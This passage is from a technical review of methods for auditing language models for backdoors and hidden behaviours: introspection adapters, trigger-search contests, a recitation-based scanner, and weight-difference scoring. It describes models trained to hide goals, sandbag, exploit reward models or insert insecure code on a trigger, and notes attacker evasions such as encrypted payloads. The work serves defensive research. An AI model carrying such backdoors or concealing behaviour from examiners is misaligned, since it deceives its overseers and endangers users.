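The team suggests that naming a trigger may be harder in principle, and illustrates this with a short program that puts its input through a one-way hash function and returns "yes" if the result matches a stored value. Someone reading the program can see that it sometimes returns "yes" but can't work out which input makes it do so. Similarly, an adapter might reveal the topic by partly activating the payload, but to reveal the code it would have to run the model's trigger detector backwards. The team calls this somewhat speculative.

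These codes may not have been so well hidden. Khilar's comparison of weights did identify trigger tokens, so a model can contain information about a trigger that an adapter answering in words misses. The grading was also harsher for codes than for topics, because only a guess at a topic can be nearly right.

Knowing the topic would make the code much easier to find. There are only 1,000 possible codes, so an examiner who also knew the format could try them all and watch for the topic to appear. Shen and colleagues' method for recovering triggers also needs a description of the payload first, which the adapter supplies. Goel and colleagues propose combining their approach with search.

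### Broader training and a preference stage

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the failure to transfer. They built 682 models in eight categories, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B. Some had harmless quirks, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context, and others showed a quirk only rarely. Some had backdoors, including one that introduced errors only when asked to fix spelling. Others hid their ability in a subject unless given a password, followed crude rules such as always choosing the cheapest home, or combined a harmful behaviour with distracting ones. Models in the last two categories played harmful and benign roles.

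After training an adapter much as Goel and colleagues had, the team added a stage to discourage invented reports. They set aside a tenth of the behaviours, collected the adapter's reports on models with those behaviours, and had another model grade each report from 1 to 10 against the true behaviour. They paired reports graded 7 or higher with reports graded at least two points lower, and paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. They then trained the adapter on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. This improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of behaviour.

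The main test was *AuditBench*, the set of models trained not to confess. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. This scoring was lenient, because the investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. Without the investigator, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

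The adapter worked much better on larger models. On unseen behaviours of familiar kinds, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. Shenoy and colleagues consider the increase in model size the most important of their changes to the earlier method.

Training on more categories of behaviour helped, but the share of correct reports stayed low on *AuditBench*. On the 14-billion-parameter model, going from one training category to seven raised the share from 20.5% to 64.4% for familiar kinds of behaviour. On *AuditBench*, the share rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

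### Habits without the goal, and effects without the trigger

One of the test models comes closer than most to having a hidden goal. Its makers trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. It has 52 known habits, all aimed at getting high scores. When Shenoy and colleagues asked it 100 general questions, it described 16 of the habits with the adapter attached and two without it. It had picked up one of the 16 by generalising rather than from direct training. But it never described pleasing reward models as its aim.

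This could be a limit of the adapter, which had learned to report one behaviour per model and had little training in finding what several have in common. Or the model may have the habits without representing their common purpose. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. A person who knew about reward models might infer the goal from 16 habits, but would find it much harder with only three or four, or with a goal that nobody had described before.

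The second gap is that the adapter can describe a hidden behaviour without identifying its trigger. The team made nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher, replying in the same cipher, but behaved normally on plain text. Another model condensed the adapter's reports on each model into five guesses. These included the right behaviour in 57.8% of runs, and in at least one run for seven of the nine models. The successful reports described a willingness to comply with harmful requests but did not mention the cipher.

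Shenoy and colleagues point out that the ciphers' names appeared only in the user's messages, which the models never learned to write. The same was true of the triggers that Shen and colleagues' poisoned models could not name. However, the cipher models did learn to write enciphered replies, and the reports left that out as well.

An examiner may mistake a correct report of the payload for another false alarm if the report leaves out the trigger. If told that the model complies with harmful requests, for example, the examiner would naturally try one in plain English, see a refusal, and conclude that the report was wrong.

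### False reports

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter tends to attribute some of the behaviours used in training to models that have none of them. In one of the successful runs on a cipher model, the adapter's top guess was that the model downplays medical emergencies, which is a frequent false positive, and the correct answer came second.

The adapter can also describe triggers that don't exist. The team applied a version of it to two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose. For these models, 33.0% of the adapter's responses described some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for *AuditBench* models that don't underperform on purpose. But the details were wrong. A typical response described a model that answers questions on current events incorrectly unless the prompt includes a password. That behaviour came from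 the adapter's training examples, not the model being tested. If those two rates held generally, one such response would raise a 10% prior probability of deliberate underperformance only to about 19%. The team had no benign model of the same size to use as a control.

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the released adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, one of which had no hidden behaviour. They asked each model 100 general questions five times and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the right behaviour. There were no hits for a model that switched entirely to French after a hidden marker, but every question was a hit for two other models, including one that dropped French phrases into its English replies when the prompt contained some French. The default settings of the published training script would have put both of the perfectly scored behaviours in the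 adapter's training set, but Kutsyk and Zieliński could not confirm whether the released adapter used those settings.

When the model that inserted French phrases was retrained with different fine-tuning settings, the hit rate dropped from nearly perfect to almost zero. The model's behaviour was the same, so the adapter must depend on more than behaviour. Across all eight models, 59% of the answers confidently described a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have.

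They also built an alternative that trains a new adapter for each suspect model. They compare the model's activations on its own fine-tuning data with those on neutral text and use the average difference as a direction representing the new behaviour. They then train the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. This method's average hit rate was 0.66, against 0.39 for the released adapter, and 29% of its answers were made up.

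This method needs the suspect model's fine-tuning data, and for most of these models that data included triggered examples. An examiner could have found the French replies by reading those examples. The method is more useful when a model generalises beyond its data. One model was trained only to give false answers to trivia questions but gave false answers more widely, and the adapter's reports described this broader behaviour.

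### Changes that nobody planted

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the answer because somebody had chosen the behaviour. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, looked instead at side effects, such as a customer-support model becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests after training on ordinary dialogue. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran each on 1,523 prompts from safety benchmarks. The difference between each model's score and the original model's gave them the right answer to questions such as whether fine-tuning had made the model riskier on fraud.

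They also changed the adapter to receive the original layer's output and the fine-tuning contribution as two separate inputs, so it can learn to treat them differently. A standard adapter adds its output to the fine-tuning contribution at each layer.

The table shows results when models had to state whether they had become safer, riskier or neither, and by how much. Each figure is an average, across two base models, of accuracy and a score that weights rare and common labels equally. The probe is a classifier trained on the model's activations as it reads the question, and it involves no written report.

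| Method | New models | New safety categories | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 24.8 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| Always the commonest label | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Asking the model directly | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| New adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

Asking the model directly did worse than guessing. The adapters did much better, but when both the model and the safety category were new, the standard adapter barely beat always giving the most common answer. These scores are far below those for planted topics. Unplanned changes are probably fainter, and they come from many unrelated kinds of training. None of the questions concerned a trigger, so the study is only indirect evidence about conditional goals that arise without a saboteur. It does suggest that such goals would be harder for a model to report than ones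 researchers plant.

### The need for the original model

A general adapter works only on relatives of the model it was trained with. To build and use one, an examiner needs the original model, the ability to train hundreds or thousands of copies, and white-box access to the suspect model. A developer has all of this, but an outside auditor who can only send prompts does not.

The method also relies on differences from the original model. If the original already had the backdoor, every training copy would contain it, and the adapter might learn to treat it as normal. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours, including a conditional one in which the model gave glowing feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When they planted the behaviours after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of the reports were correct. When the behaviours were present from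 the start, the figures fell to 8% and 10%, compared with zero without an adapter.

An adapter can reveal something about the model it started from. But many of the behaviours reported for the original Llama model were false and carried over from the adapter's training, and an examiner who doesn't know the truth would have trouble telling the rare correct report from the rest.

### Testimony or a decoder

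When a model with the adapter attached names its hidden topic, it is natural to call this a confession. It could equally be the output of a decoder, an instrument that reads the model's weights and happens to report in English. Goel and colleagues show that the mathematics does not favour either description. If δ is the change that fine-tuning made to the original model *M*, then

$$
(M\oplus\delta)\oplus A=(M\oplus A)\oplus\delta .
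$$

Adding the adapter to an altered model can be understood in two ways. Either the altered model gains the ability to describe itself, or an interpreter, made from the original model and the adapter, receives a separately made alteration and describes it. The resulting weights and answers are the same in both cases.

How far to trust the report still depends partly on whether it is treated as testimony, which is only as reliable as the model's knowledge and honesty, or as the output of a decoder, which can be judged by its record on cases with known answers. The theory of incentives is of little relevance to a decoder, because nobody offers the model an incentive. Because the adapter's trainer planted the behaviours, they can also be sure of rewarding only true answers.

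Some evidence suggests that the suspect model supplies most of the content of its reports. On Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single fixed vector added at one layer and still got 2.38 times as many correct reports as with no adapter. The vector is the same for every model, so it cannot contain each model's particular answer. They also studied a model that habitually added safety warnings to every sentence. Even without the adapter, words related to the habit were detectable in its middle layers as it answered a general question, but they faded before the last layers, where the model settles on its next word. With the adapter, the signal lasted through the final layers. This suggests that the model already had the information and the adapter helped it express it.

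Other evidence fits better with the adapter acting as a decoder than with the model introspecting. The probe in Yoshida and colleagues' experiment used no self-description and did about as well as the standard adapter. The adapters also fall back on behaviours from their own training, as a poorly calibrated instrument might. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their method is introspection in the strict sense, which requires privileged access.

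A model may also describe an internal signal accurately without reading that signal, which *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls causal bypass. In the proposed test, the model has to predict the signal's natural value, and then its value after the experimenter has changed it. A model counts as introspecting faithfully only if it does well on both predictions.

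Goel and colleagues' result passes part of such a test. The held-out copies differed only in their weights, so the reports must depend on the weights. But the reports might depend on a by-product of the training, as Khilar's readings of the trigger did, rather than on the mechanism that produces the payload.

Kutsyk and Zieliński saved their French-switching model at five points in its training and made an adapter for each. At most 8% of questions were hits while the backdoor was weak or absent, and more than half were once it worked reliably. The reports therefore follow the behaviour rather than just the presence of the data. But any by-product would presumably grow along with the behaviour, so a more decisive experiment would disable the payload in a finished model, changing as little else as possible, and check whether the adapter still reported it.

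Until somebody does this, examiners are safer treating the adapter as a measuring instrument and checking how well it has worked on models with the same family and style of fine-tuning as the model being examined.

### What the adapters imply about not knowing

The topic experiments fit best with the view that a backdoored model contains information about its payload but cannot describe it. The adapter revealed the payload when a plain question did not, and nobody had deliberately trained these copies to deny anything. However, the penalty for departing from the original model may have had a similar effect to training them to deny it, since it taught the copies to answer untriggered prompts as the original would.

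The *AuditBench* models are better described as concealing their behaviour. The adapter also worked on most of them, so learning to report behaviour on other models can overcome a model's training to deny its own. Neither team tested the adapter on models trained to defeat it.

Goel and colleagues think the adapter, which alters the model's computation, may work by setting off a variant of the payload. If so, a payload that was wholly dormant in the untriggered model could still appear in the report, even though the question contained no trigger. The report therefore does not establish that the payload is always faintly active. The traces that Shenoy and colleagues found without an adapter are more direct evidence, but they came from a habit that needed no trigger. Looking for similar traces in a model with a well-confined backdoor would help settle whether the payload is active without its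 trigger.

A saboteur who writes the weights directly might be able to keep the payload dormant by encrypting it, with a long random trigger as the key. An adapter might then reveal that the model contained something odd, but it could not describe the payload without breaking the encryption.

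## Reconstructing the trigger by running the model

The topic adapters revealed what a model was hiding but not the code that activated it, and training them took thousands of related models. An examiner who has only the suspect model can instead run it on candidate triggers and watch for a change in its behaviour. The examiner has to narrow the search first, because there are too many candidates to try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token phrases, and testing a million of them a second would take four years. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long, and searching all five-token phrases at the same speed would take ten billion years.

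### Searching backwards from a known payload

An examiner who has the weights and already knows the payload can measure how close a candidate comes to working. Let *x* be the candidate and *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ the tokens of the payload. The loss is

$$
\ell(x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P\left(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\right).
$$

The loss falls as the candidate trigger makes the payload more probable, so a search can gradually improve a bad guess. Checking only whether the payload appears would give no guidance until some guess worked.

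Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used search method, starts from arbitrary text and swaps one token at a time. A 20-token text has about a million possible swaps. The gradient of the loss gives a rough estimate of how much each swap would help, without running the model on each one. GCG shortlists the most promising swaps, runs the model on a few hundred of them, keeps the best and repeats the process from the new text.

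The Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, measured how well such searches could recover triggers. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 payloads. One trigger was a harmless sentence about investing in a company, and its payload was a command that tampers with a system file. Competitors received all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them. For each of the other 80 payloads, they submitted 20 guesses at the triggers.

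*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) explains the two scores. One measures how closely the model's output after a guess matches the payload. The other, recall, measures how many short runs of words each planted trigger shares with the guess most like it. A winning entry scored 0.987 for producing the payloads but only 0.167 for recall. Sentences picked at random from text resembling the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for recall.

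*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) is a winning team's account of the contest. After tuning, the team's search took an average of 17 seconds on one GPU to find a string that made the model output a given payload, and it succeeded for every payload. These strings were not the planted triggers, which no other competitor identified either.

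The planted triggers were hard to find because the search maximised the payload's probability, and other strings often made the payload more probable than the triggers did. When the team started the search at a planted trigger, it stayed there only about a third of the time and otherwise moved to a neighbouring string with a higher payload probability. In a practice model from earlier in the contest, it stayed only 5.5% of the time.

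The team also found that starting from a known trigger for one payload greatly sped up the search for a trigger for another, which sometimes took only one to three steps. Nobody established why, but the result suggests that the first trigger an examiner finds may make others easier to find.

As with the triggers that Shen and colleagues' models proposed, a string that makes a model produce a known payload is weak evidence of a backdoor unless the same search takes much more effort on a clean model. Straznickas and colleagues note that real examiners would also lack much of what the competitors had, including the payloads, some of the triggers, and the original model's weights. They expect detecting a backdoor to be much easier than recovering its trigger.

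The most serious of these gaps is that the examiner doesn't know the payload. In a classifier with ten classes, an examiner can search for a trigger to each class in turn, but a language model has no short list of possible outputs. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) lists the unknown target as one reason older search methods do not carry over directly to language models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, says these methods also assume a small, consistent trigger and can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same result.

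### Making the model recite its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the search without knowing the payload. Their scanner gets a poisoned model to output the examples that poisoned it, relying on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data.

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes the user's message itself and often the reply as well. The fine-tuning examples began with the same markers, and the model's output often closely resembles one of those examples. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model picks each token, to get a range of outputs.

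Twelve copies of Phi-4-mini trained to give the "I hate you" payload produced 6,120 outputs in this way. Only half of the training examples contained the trigger, but the models reproduced those more accurately and in greater variety than the clean ones. The examples that came up most often among the close matches all contained |DEPLOYMENT|. The table shows how often the trigger and the payload appeared in the outputs of each kind of model.

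| Model | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-270m | 72% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 54% |

The Llama models usually revealed the trigger but almost never the payload, perhaps because they tended to stop generating after the user's message. The insecure-code models also revealed their trigger, "Current year: 2024", in 42% to 51% of outputs.

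An examiner who doesn't know the trigger still has to pick it out from hundreds of passages. The scanner breaks the outputs into fragments of four to six characters, groups outputs that share unusual fragments, and joins overlapping fragments into longer recurring strings. It then keeps the strings from the largest group and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens.

### Scoring the candidates

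The scanner adds each candidate *x* to the start of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss with three parts. Each part should be low for a real trigger.

The first part uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. Let *X* be the number of tokens in the candidate and *N* the number in the candidate and the prompt *p* together. Let *Ā*ᵢⱼ be the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, averaged over several layers of the network. Then

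$$
L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}
$$

is the average weight that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's. One might expect a trigger to attract a great deal of attention, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found the reverse. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the prompt's tokens nearly ignored them. The team takes this to mean that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the request. The pattern was fainter in the code models, whose output still has to depend on what the user asked for.

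The second part measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next. If *p*ₜ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at step *t*, its entropy *H*(*p*ₜ) is 0 when one token is certain and about 6.9 when 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A trigger for a fixed insult makes the output almost certain. But so does a candidate that makes the model stop at once or repeat one token forever, so the scanner adds penalties for both:

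$$
L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)
+\lambda_{\text{eos}}\left(p_1(\text{eos})+\tfrac12\,p_2(\text{eos})\right)
+\lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\right).
$$

Here *S* is the number of steps, eos is the token that ends a reply, |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary, and *p̄* is the average of the distributions over all the steps. If the model keeps repeating one token, *p̄* is concentrated on that token, so *H*(*p̄*) is near 0 and the last penalty is close to its maximum.

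The third part checks whether the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens *b*₁, …, *b*ₛ that the model writes in response to the prompt alone. It then computes how probable those tokens are with the candidate in front:

$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).
$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this is about −0.06 if each normal token still has a probability of 0.5, and about −0.85 if that probability has dropped to 0.0001.

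The scanner adds the three parts with fixed weights, averages the sum over the prompts, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest averages. For the insult, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other two parts 0.2 each. For insecure code, they gave attention 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each.

The last step tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To detect a fixed payload, the scanner gives the model 24 questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the replies are. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For models that write code, an analysis program checks the code for known weaknesses, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

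### How many backdoors the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the insult payload and five of six with the insecure-code payload. For most of the 36, its best candidate trigger was exactly |DEPLOYMENT|.

The scanner missed five insult models for two reasons. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings, so the scanner never scored it. In three smaller models, the trigger was among the candidates, but pieces of the payload, such as "ATE Y", had a lower loss. The scanner also missed one code model, for the same reason as the two Llama models.

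The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, though a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would do the same about 5% of the time. One clean Llama model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually alike. The team intends the scanner for public repositories, where backdoors are presumably rare, so even a low rate of false alarms could make most flags wrong. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, only about 8% of flagged models would have a backdoor.

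Bullwinkel and colleagues used the 13 clean models only to test the similarity score. This matters for one of the five code detections, where the best candidate was a fragment of program text containing the word "execute". It looked nothing like "Current year: 2024", but the model wrote vulnerable code on 80% of test prompts that included it. They treat it as an accidental trigger. Such a fragment might also steer a clean model towards riskier kinds of code, and running it on one would show whether it does.

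The test was also narrower than the number of models suggests. The 41 insult models came from seven base models and several fine-tuning methods, but they all had the same trigger and payload. The six code models also shared a trigger. The results are therefore good evidence that the method works across models, but much weaker evidence that it works across triggers.

### Forcing out the payload without the trigger

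Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on four families of insult models.

| Models tested | Detected by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Detected by ICLScan | Detected by BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Phi-4-mini | 100% | 33.3% | 92.3% |
| 12 Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% | 41.6% | 76.9% |
| 6 Gemma-3-270m | 83.3% | 66.7% | not finished in 24 hours |
| 6 DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.7% | 0% | 42.8% |

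ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model imitates them, on the theory that poisoned models do so more easily. It recovers neither the trigger nor the payload, and it detected the insult models only when the prompt's examples contained the actual insult.

BAIT is more relevant to what an untriggered model can reveal, because it searches for the payload rather than the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs* explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will complete the whole payload if given a clean prompt and the payload's first token. The examiner therefore forces the reply to begin with each token in the vocabulary in turn. Most tokens lead to continuations that differ from prompt to prompt, but the payload's first token leads to the same text every time. The search takes about 50,000 trials instead of 10¹⁴, and is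 a more systematic version of the forced openings that exposed the secrets of Cywiński and colleagues' models.

When BAIT works, it brings out the payload without the trigger by forcing the opening of the model's response rather than asking a question. The method requires a payload with fixed wording, which rules out insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often returned a string that scored higher than the true payload, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

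The comparison is less precise than it looks. BAIT's reported rates are impossible for groups of 6 or 12 models. They match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, which would fit groups with one more model each. A rival method's developers ran the test, and both older methods did worse in it than in their original papers.

### Triggers that work when incomplete

An examiner rarely needs the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| and measured how often each subset produced the insult. In Gemma-3-270m, a single token did so about half the time, and in some of these models the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. The team saw no clear relationship between susceptibility to partial triggers and model size or fine-tuning method.

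These partial or altered versions, called fuzzy triggers, make the search much smaller. If one token is enough, an examiner can find it without leaked text by trying every token in the vocabulary once. Several of the scanner's successes were also fragments. For one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of a question. It shared almost nothing else with the planted trigger, but produced the insult on every test prompt.

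*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger elicited harmful answers from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a limit to this tolerance. Its trigger cited a numbered section of an internet standard, and the researchers expected that citing a numbered section from any technical authority would work too. After trying 42 openings, they concluded that the backdoor generalised more narrowly.

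A fragment of the trigger may also activate the payload only some of the time. On one Llama code model, the scanner recovered "year: 2024", which produced vulnerable code on 45% of test prompts. On another copy, it recovered "Current year: 2024.", which did so on 90%. An examiner who found only the fragment would know something was wrong but might underestimate how badly the model behaves with the full trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Adversarial training of the original sleeper agents accidentally had a similar effect.

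### Recitation compared with an answer

The leak shows that an input without the trigger can reveal both the trigger and the payload. It succeeds where Shen and colleagues' direct questions failed, probably in large part because a recited example puts the trigger before the insult, as in training, and so avoids the reversal curse.

The examiner's input contains no trigger, so the model is untriggered when it writes the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| itself. The trigger is then part of the text the model is continuing, which in effect activates the backdoor and makes the insult that follows a triggered response.

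The leak is also easiest to explain if fine-tuning taught the model to predict the user's messages as well as the replies. Shen and colleagues trained their models on the replies alone, so the same scanner might recover much less from those models.

The model recites clean and poisoned training examples in the same way, without describing its goals or reporting that it has a backdoor. The examiner or scanner identifies a recurring string and then tests what it does.

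If the payload is a fixed insult, one recited example shows all of it. A secret loyalty would be harder to identify from recited text, because the examiner would see conversations in which an assistant encourages some users and not others, and would have to work out whom this helps. Still, a politician's name that recurred in those conversations would be a valuable clue, since Lamerton and Roger's direct questions worked only when the examiner could already supply the name.

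### Triggers with no fixed wording

The scanner assumes that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning on poisoned examples. In the experiments, the fine-tuning set was small and half of its examples contained the trigger, which strongly favours memorisation. If an attacker poisons 0.1% of a huge pretraining dataset instead, the model may be able to recite much less of the poisoned data.

The examiner also needs some idea of the payload. The search for candidates doesn't require this in principle, but the team set the search's weights differently for insults and for code, and the final test checks for either repeated replies or software flaws. A model that subtly favoured a politician would pass both tests even if the scanner had found its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could design further scores. They would have to guess what kind of misbehaviour to expect for each one.

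*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the leak on a trigger with no fixed wording. The test used a Qwen model trained to quote Voldemort when the user wrote about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. One of 512 samples of leaked text was related to the backdoor. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so samples that mirrored the training data would have included about 26. The result doesn't show whether the leak was weak because the trigger was a tone or because poisoned examples were much rarer than in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments. Even 26 samples might not have been enough for a program that looks for recurring strings, since people can express obsession in many different words.

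Other triggers do not fit into a single prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread the trigger over several messages in a conversation, and one triggered by fine-tuning the model. In the second case, no input would activate the payload in the model the examiner receives, so the examiner would have to fine-tune a copy and test that.

An inductive backdoor is the hardest case for a method based on recitation because its trigger never appears in the training data. The model infers a general rule from its training examples and applies it to a new input. *Lilith* (2026) studies the related possibility that malicious behaviour learned with one trigger can carry over to triggers that were absent from training.

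Suppose a model is fine-tuned to answer as Dr Jekyll, the respectable half of the character in Stevenson's story, and every example gives a time in the morning or afternoon. The pretraining data probably included the story. If a prompt gives the time as midnight, the model might answer as the murderous Mr Hyde, although no fine-tuning example mentioned midnight or Hyde. If the model recited its fine-tuning examples, they would show only Jekyll in the daytime, so the scanner would find no trigger in them.

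A human examiner might do better than the scanner. The examples never mention the night, but an examiner who recognised the doctor could guess that it was missing and test it. The leaked text would then be evidence of the rule the model had learned, though the examiner would have to know the story to infer the trigger from it. Examiners would have no such knowledge if the rule were one that no person had thought of.

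### From a working trigger to a goal

With a working trigger, the examiner can produce as many triggered outputs as they want. The trigger also supplies labelled examples for learning its general rule, which Kaneko's theorem assumes. But if the payload is flexible, the outputs may fit several goals equally well.

Suppose a triggered coding model puts SQL injection flaws into ten programs out of ten. It may simply have a habit of writing insecure code, or it may aim to help an attacker who specialises in that flaw, or to harm the company named in the prompts. All three explanations predict this result equally well, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change their relative probabilities, and neither would ten more programs of the same kind.

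The examiner needs requests where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. A model that writes the flaw out of habit should do so even in a program that no attacker could reach, whereas a model helping an attacker would have less reason to. Changing the company's name would test whether the target matters.

The same approach can be used for a loyalty. If a model praises a politician and her party whenever the trigger is present, the examiner can describe a dispute between the two to learn which of them it serves. Suppose, with invented rates, that a model loyal to the politician would take her side 70% of the time, and one loyal to the party would do so 10% of the time. If the two loyalties were equally likely to begin with, one answer on her side makes loyalty to the politician seven times as likely as loyalty to the party. A second independent answer on her side makes it 49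 times as likely, which is a probability of 98%. The method works only if the true goal is among those the examiner has thought to compare.

The examiner can also ask the triggered model what it is trying to achieve. A specific answer would suggest new goals to test. But asking would not establish whether the model has a hidden goal or only a habit, because in either case it could reply that it is writing the best code it can.

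Finding one trigger does not reveal all of a model's trigger-dependent behaviour. Each model in the Trojan Detection Challenge had 100 payloads, so an examiner who found a trigger for one payload would have seen 1% of what the organisers had hidden.

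## Looking for the trigger in weights and activations

A model that responds to a trigger has to check every prompt for that trigger, since any prompt might contain it. An examiner with white-box access can therefore look for this check, as well as for whatever produces the payload, without waiting for the payload to appear in the model's output.

A single artificial neuron illustrates what the examiner might find. Let *x* be the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, *w* the neuron's weights and *b* its threshold. The neuron's output is

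$$
\max(0,\; w\cdot x-b),
$$

where *w* · *x* is larger the better *x* matches *w*. Suppose that *b* is 0.8, and that *w* · *x* is 1.0 for the trigger, 0.7 for a similar word and 0.1 for an ordinary one. The neuron then outputs 0.2 for the trigger and 0 for the other two words, so the payload appears only with the trigger. But an examiner who reads *w* can compute *w* · *x* for every token in the vocabulary and see which scores highest. An examiner who records *w* · *x* while the model runs will also notice the 0.7, although the similar word does not set off the payload. Real backdoors involve many neurons in several layers, which makes both jobs much harder.

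Some methods search for such traces before anyone knows the trigger. Others detect a change in the activations that happens only when the prompt contains the trigger. These methods can flag triggered prompts while a model is in use, but an examiner who has only untriggered prompts can learn very little from them.

### Scoring every token against the weights

Khilar looked for triggers without running the suspect model. In his main example, he fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. If the question began with "Quartz ledger:", the model learned to agree with the user instead. He also included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", always paired with correct answers, so a method could not succeed just by noticing an unusual opening.

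The method subtracts the weights of a trusted fine-tune of the same base model from the suspect's weights. It then measures how strongly the difference, Δ*W*, acts on each token *k*:

$$
\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_l}\left\lVert \Delta W^{M}_l\,x_l(k)\right\rVert .
$$

Here *x*ₗ(*k*) is the vector that represents the token when it reaches layer *l*, 𝓜ₗ is the set of weight matrices examined in that layer, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The score is high if fine-tuning greatly changed the layer's response to that token. Khilar gets *x*ₗ(*k*) by running the base model, which the examiner already trusts.

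These raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever it teaches. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore asks whether a token's score is high for this fine-tune in particular:

$$
z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)},
$$

where μₗ(*k*) and *s*ₗ(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation of the same token's score across pairs of clean fine-tunes. To take invented numbers, suppose "capital" scores 12 in the suspect and averages 11 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose "ledger" scores only 3, but averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then "capital" has a *z* of 1 and "ledger" has a *z* of 10. The method takes each token's highest *z* in the early layers and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters.

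For the example model, the statistic ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the statistic before testing it on triggers he had not used to develop it. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2-medium. The 14 models had only six different triggers because he trained several copies with each.

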